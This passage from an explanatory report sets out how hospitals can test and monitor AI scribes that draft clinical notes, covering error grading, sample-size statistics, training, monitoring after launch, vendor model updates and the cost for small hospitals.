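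A hospital that skips the pilot may discover a common fault only after it has affected thousands of records. But HCA's Michael Schlosser told KFF that some products work in a pilot because of the extra support and excitement around it, then fail when the hospital group tries to use them everywhere. The hospital should therefore widen use in stages and include some reluctant doctors early.

### Grading the errors

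Reviewers should grade each error by the harm it could cause, so that the hospital can fix wrong doses before wrong pronouns.

Doctors won't always agree on how to grade errors. On UC Davis's scale from 0 to 5, physicians gave a 3 to the false instruction "increase dose if symptoms improve", a 4 to a wrong dose in the plan and a 5 to a mistaken statement that the patient should continue her current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Another doctor could reasonably rank these differently. Taylor and colleagues recommend calibrating the scale locally. A hospital could do this by having two people grade the same errors and discuss the differences.

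The UC Davis team also combined the ratings into a quality score. Each of the four error types contributes up to one point:

Points = 1 − 0.2 × severity

A perfect draft scores 4. A draft with a single error of the highest severity still scores 3, which looks like a good result. In the pilot, 19 drafts contained a potentially serious error, but only 11 scored below 3. A hospital that uses such a score should count serious errors separately.

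### How many drafts are enough?

If a pilot finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be well above zero. Suppose a share p of all drafts contains a serious error. The chance that n drafts contain none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 drafts, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. With 300 drafts, the limit is about 1%. Even if 3% of drafts had a serious error, reviewers would find none in about one in 20 pilots of 100 drafts, by chance.

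If the pilot does find a serious error, it takes more drafts to rule out a rate of 1%:

| Serious errors found | Drafts needed to rule out a rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

This is a hard test to pass. A scribe with a true serious error rate of 0.5% would complete 300 drafts without a serious error only 22% of the time. A scribe like the one at UC Davis would have about 16 serious errors in 300 drafts. A 1% target therefore makes more sense for signed notes, which clinicians have already corrected. For unedited drafts, it is more realistic to estimate the error rate and learn which errors are common.

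The 19 serious errors in 356 drafts at UC Davis give a rate of 5.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 8.2%. If the hospital had set a limit of 5%, it could not have told from these drafts whether the scribe met it. Narrowing the interval to about plus or minus one percentage point would take around 1,900 drafts.

These calculations assume that the drafts are independent and that reviewers find every serious error. One doctor's drafts tend to resemble each other, so 300 drafts from three doctors are less informative than 300 from 30 doctors. UC Davis's physicians rated a median of 11 drafts each, so a hospital would need about 27 physicians to reach 300 at that rate. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, 300 apparently clean drafts rule out a serious error rate of 2%, not 1%.

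### Thresholds and training

The hospital should decide before the pilot what results would make it expand, continue or stop. If it waits until afterwards, people who have spent months on the project will be tempted to explain away bad results, and doctors who like the tool will probably support them. The rules could be:

- **Expand** if the pilot rules out a serious error in more than 1% of signed notes.
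- **Continue at the same size** if the result is unclear.
- **Pause** if the same serious fault, such as a wrong allergy, reaches signed notes twice.

CHAI describes its limits as reference points that each hospital should adapt. For signed notes, it sets a target of zero known clinically significant errors, and it recommends a safety review whenever a signed note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. The review is a sensible response to an error, but a hospital can easily meet the target if it doesn't look for errors.

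One of CHAI's reference points is also misleading. CHAI recommends measuring the share of notes with at least one significant error and comparing it with 26.3%, a figure from Anderson and colleagues' test of five scribes. But that figure is the share of key facts that were missing or wrong, so the two aren't comparable. A hospital shouldn't conclude that its scribe is safe because only 20% of its notes have a significant error.

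Users need training for their own role before they start, as the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. The best training material is the errors found in the hospital's own tests. Doctors should learn to say examination findings aloud and to check allergies, medicines and the plan especially carefully. Otherwise, a doctor may see a swollen leg, not mention it, and assume the scribe has recorded it.

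The training could also include practice drafts with planted errors. Doctors would see which errors they missed, and the hospital would get a rough estimate of how well its staff review drafts. That estimate may be too optimistic, since people tend to be more careful when they expect a test. Training also has limits, as physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed AI advice even after 20 hours of training.

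### What to watch after the launch

The most direct check is to compare a random sample of signed notes with the audio, which the hospital has to do before the supplier deletes the recordings. CHAI reports that suppliers keep audio for between zero and about 90 days.

A monthly sample is unlikely to reveal a change in the rate of rare errors. If a hospital checks 100 signed notes a month and the rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number rises only from one to two, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A rise in omissions of any severity from 18% to 30% would be much easier to see. The hospital can therefore watch the common errors for early signs of a problem and combine several months of data to track the serious ones.

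Most suppliers can probably report how much of each draft doctors changed, but a fall in editing could mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them. At UC Davis, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, yet rated all 26 drafts they assessed as free of concerns. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3%, although some of their drafts scored very low for quality. Much of the editing probably reflects personal style.

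If reviewers start editing drafts less, the hospital can find out why by checking some of the unedited notes against the recordings. If the notes contain few errors, the drafts are probably good, but obvious errors mean the review is poor. The hospital can also check how long reviewers take between opening and signing a draft, since nobody can read a 1,500-word note in 20 seconds.

Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes with heavy editing and the share with none. Their own data came from the supplier, which could provide note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes because of technical problems. Before buying the product, a hospital should confirm that it will get this information. CHAI also recommends checking the software's logs to confirm that a clinician signed every note, but a signature doesn't show that the clinician read the note.

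The hospital should compare results by language, accent and patient group. CHAI suggests measuring the word error rate, roughly the share of words the speech recognition gets wrong, and taking action if two groups differ by more than ten percentage points. With this limit, a hospital could miss a serious problem. If the rate is 4% for one group and 12% for another, the gap is only eight points, but the second group's rate is three times as high. CHAI sensibly recommends reporting the ratio as well.

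The hospital should also compare the finished notes, because the word error rate counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not". Random samples will contain few patients from small groups. If 5% of visits involve an interpreter, a sample of 300 notes will include about 15 of them, and even if none of those 15 has a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 18%. The hospital would need to check extra notes from these visits.

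**Incident reports.** The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend recording AI errors in the hospital's existing incident system. The form could include a question about whether AI drafted the text. They also encourage hospitals to share reports, without identifying details, with an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals. If a fault causes one incident at each of 50 hospitals, each hospital may think it was an isolated mistake, but the independent body would see the pattern in the shared reports. As with HCA's Nurse Handoff, fewer reports would be only weak evidence of better safety.

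### When the model changes

Test results apply to the version the hospital tested. In its model card for MedLM, Google Cloud recommended a full evaluation even after a change of prompt, because the change could affect other parts of the model's performance. For example, telling the model to include every important negative finding could reduce omissions, but it could also lead the model to write that the heart sounds were normal when nobody had listened to them.

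MedLM's withdrawal was a much bigger change, because good results with MedLM didn't show that the model replacing it was safe. Customers also had to prepare for the comparison before Google ended access, because nobody could run MedLM afterwards. A hospital that hadn't saved MedLM's drafts for a set of test cases had nothing to compare the new model's drafts with.

Many changes are smaller and less visible. CHAI's working group lists unannounced updates by suppliers as a common problem. HCA's scribe went through about 300 versions, changing roughly every three days, which is too often for any hospital to run a 300-draft pilot on each version.

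A more practical approach is to keep a library of test cases and run the old and new versions on all of them. HCA stores de-identified data from its scribe for this purpose. How much more testing the hospital needs then depends on the change:

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Everything, including a silent test and a new pilot |
| The prompt or note template | All stored cases, then a sample of new drafts from each specialty affected |
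| The speech recognition | Recordings with noise, accents and drug names, and the notes drafted from them |
| The connection to the health record | Whether the right patient's current data reaches the right part of the draft |
| The specialty, language or task | New simulated cases and a pilot for that use |

To judge a new version, a hospital needs to know which cases the system gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 15 of 300 stored cases. The new one corrects 12 of these but makes a serious error in four other cases, so the total falls to seven. This is probably an improvement, but the doctors have learned to look for the old faults and may not expect the new ones. The hospital should examine those four cases before it switches, and warn its doctors if the faults remain.

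The hospital can do none of this if the supplier doesn't announce its changes, so the contract should require the supplier to announce them. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* includes disclosure of updates and retraining, deadlines for reporting and fixing a drop in performance, and the customer's right to approve significant changes to the algorithm. CHAI also recommends a right to audit the supplier and a way to end the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) places vendor evaluation and contract negotiation before implementation, when the hospital can still choose another product.

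The contract should also give the hospital enough notice to test a new version, and a way to return to the old one if the new one fails. A supplier with hundreds of customers may refuse to let each of them approve every update, but it can reasonably offer advance notice. CHAI recommends recording the model version and settings used for each visit. If a fault appears later, the hospital can find every note the faulty version drafted.

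### How many hospitals test locally?

AI scribes have spread quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate that 73% of US hospitals used AI to document visits in 2025. A third used it to summarise charts for nursing handoffs.

The national figures on testing, however, are for predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals evaluated such tools for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% monitored them after introducing them. These figures probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals test and monitor their tools, because ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office that published the survey results, notes that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models.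 A hospital that tested one model out of ten could therefore count as testing. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that in 2023, hospitals often didn't check models on their own patients' data before using them.

Local testing may well be less common for scribes. A hospital can automatically compare a sepsis prediction with what happened to the patient, but somebody has to read a note to check whether it is right.

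### Can small hospitals afford this?

The strongest objection to this procedure is that few hospitals have the staff for it. HCA has three hospitals where its engineers and clinicians develop new tools together, but CHAI notes that community health centres often have limited IT, small compliance teams, high staff turnover and little power to negotiate with suppliers.

Small hospitals are using these tools anyway. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were about eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after accounting for other differences. They found no significant difference in the use of generative AI.

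Hospitals could share the work. CHAI suggests that health centres explore shared services and consortia, and Biro and colleagues call for a standard test that different organisations can repeat. Schlosser hopes that suppliers will build more safety checks into their products. He also raises the possibility of government funding, similar to the programme that helped US hospitals adopt electronic records.

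Hospitals could reduce the cost of testing considerably by sharing results. If ten hospitals each check 30 drafts, they have 300 between them. They would need to use the same version of the scribe with similar settings, and the average could still hide one hospital where it works badly. Suppliers would also have to let hospitals share the results.

Each hospital would still have to check some things itself, such as whether the scribe works with its record system, how well it handles the languages its patients speak, and whether its doctors review the drafts properly. Reviewing thirty local drafts would probably reveal a scribe that often fails there, but finding no serious errors in them would only rule out a serious error rate above about 10%. At ten minutes per draft, the review takes five hours. A clinic that can't spare that time before the launch, and some time each month afterwards,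 should probably wait until it can.
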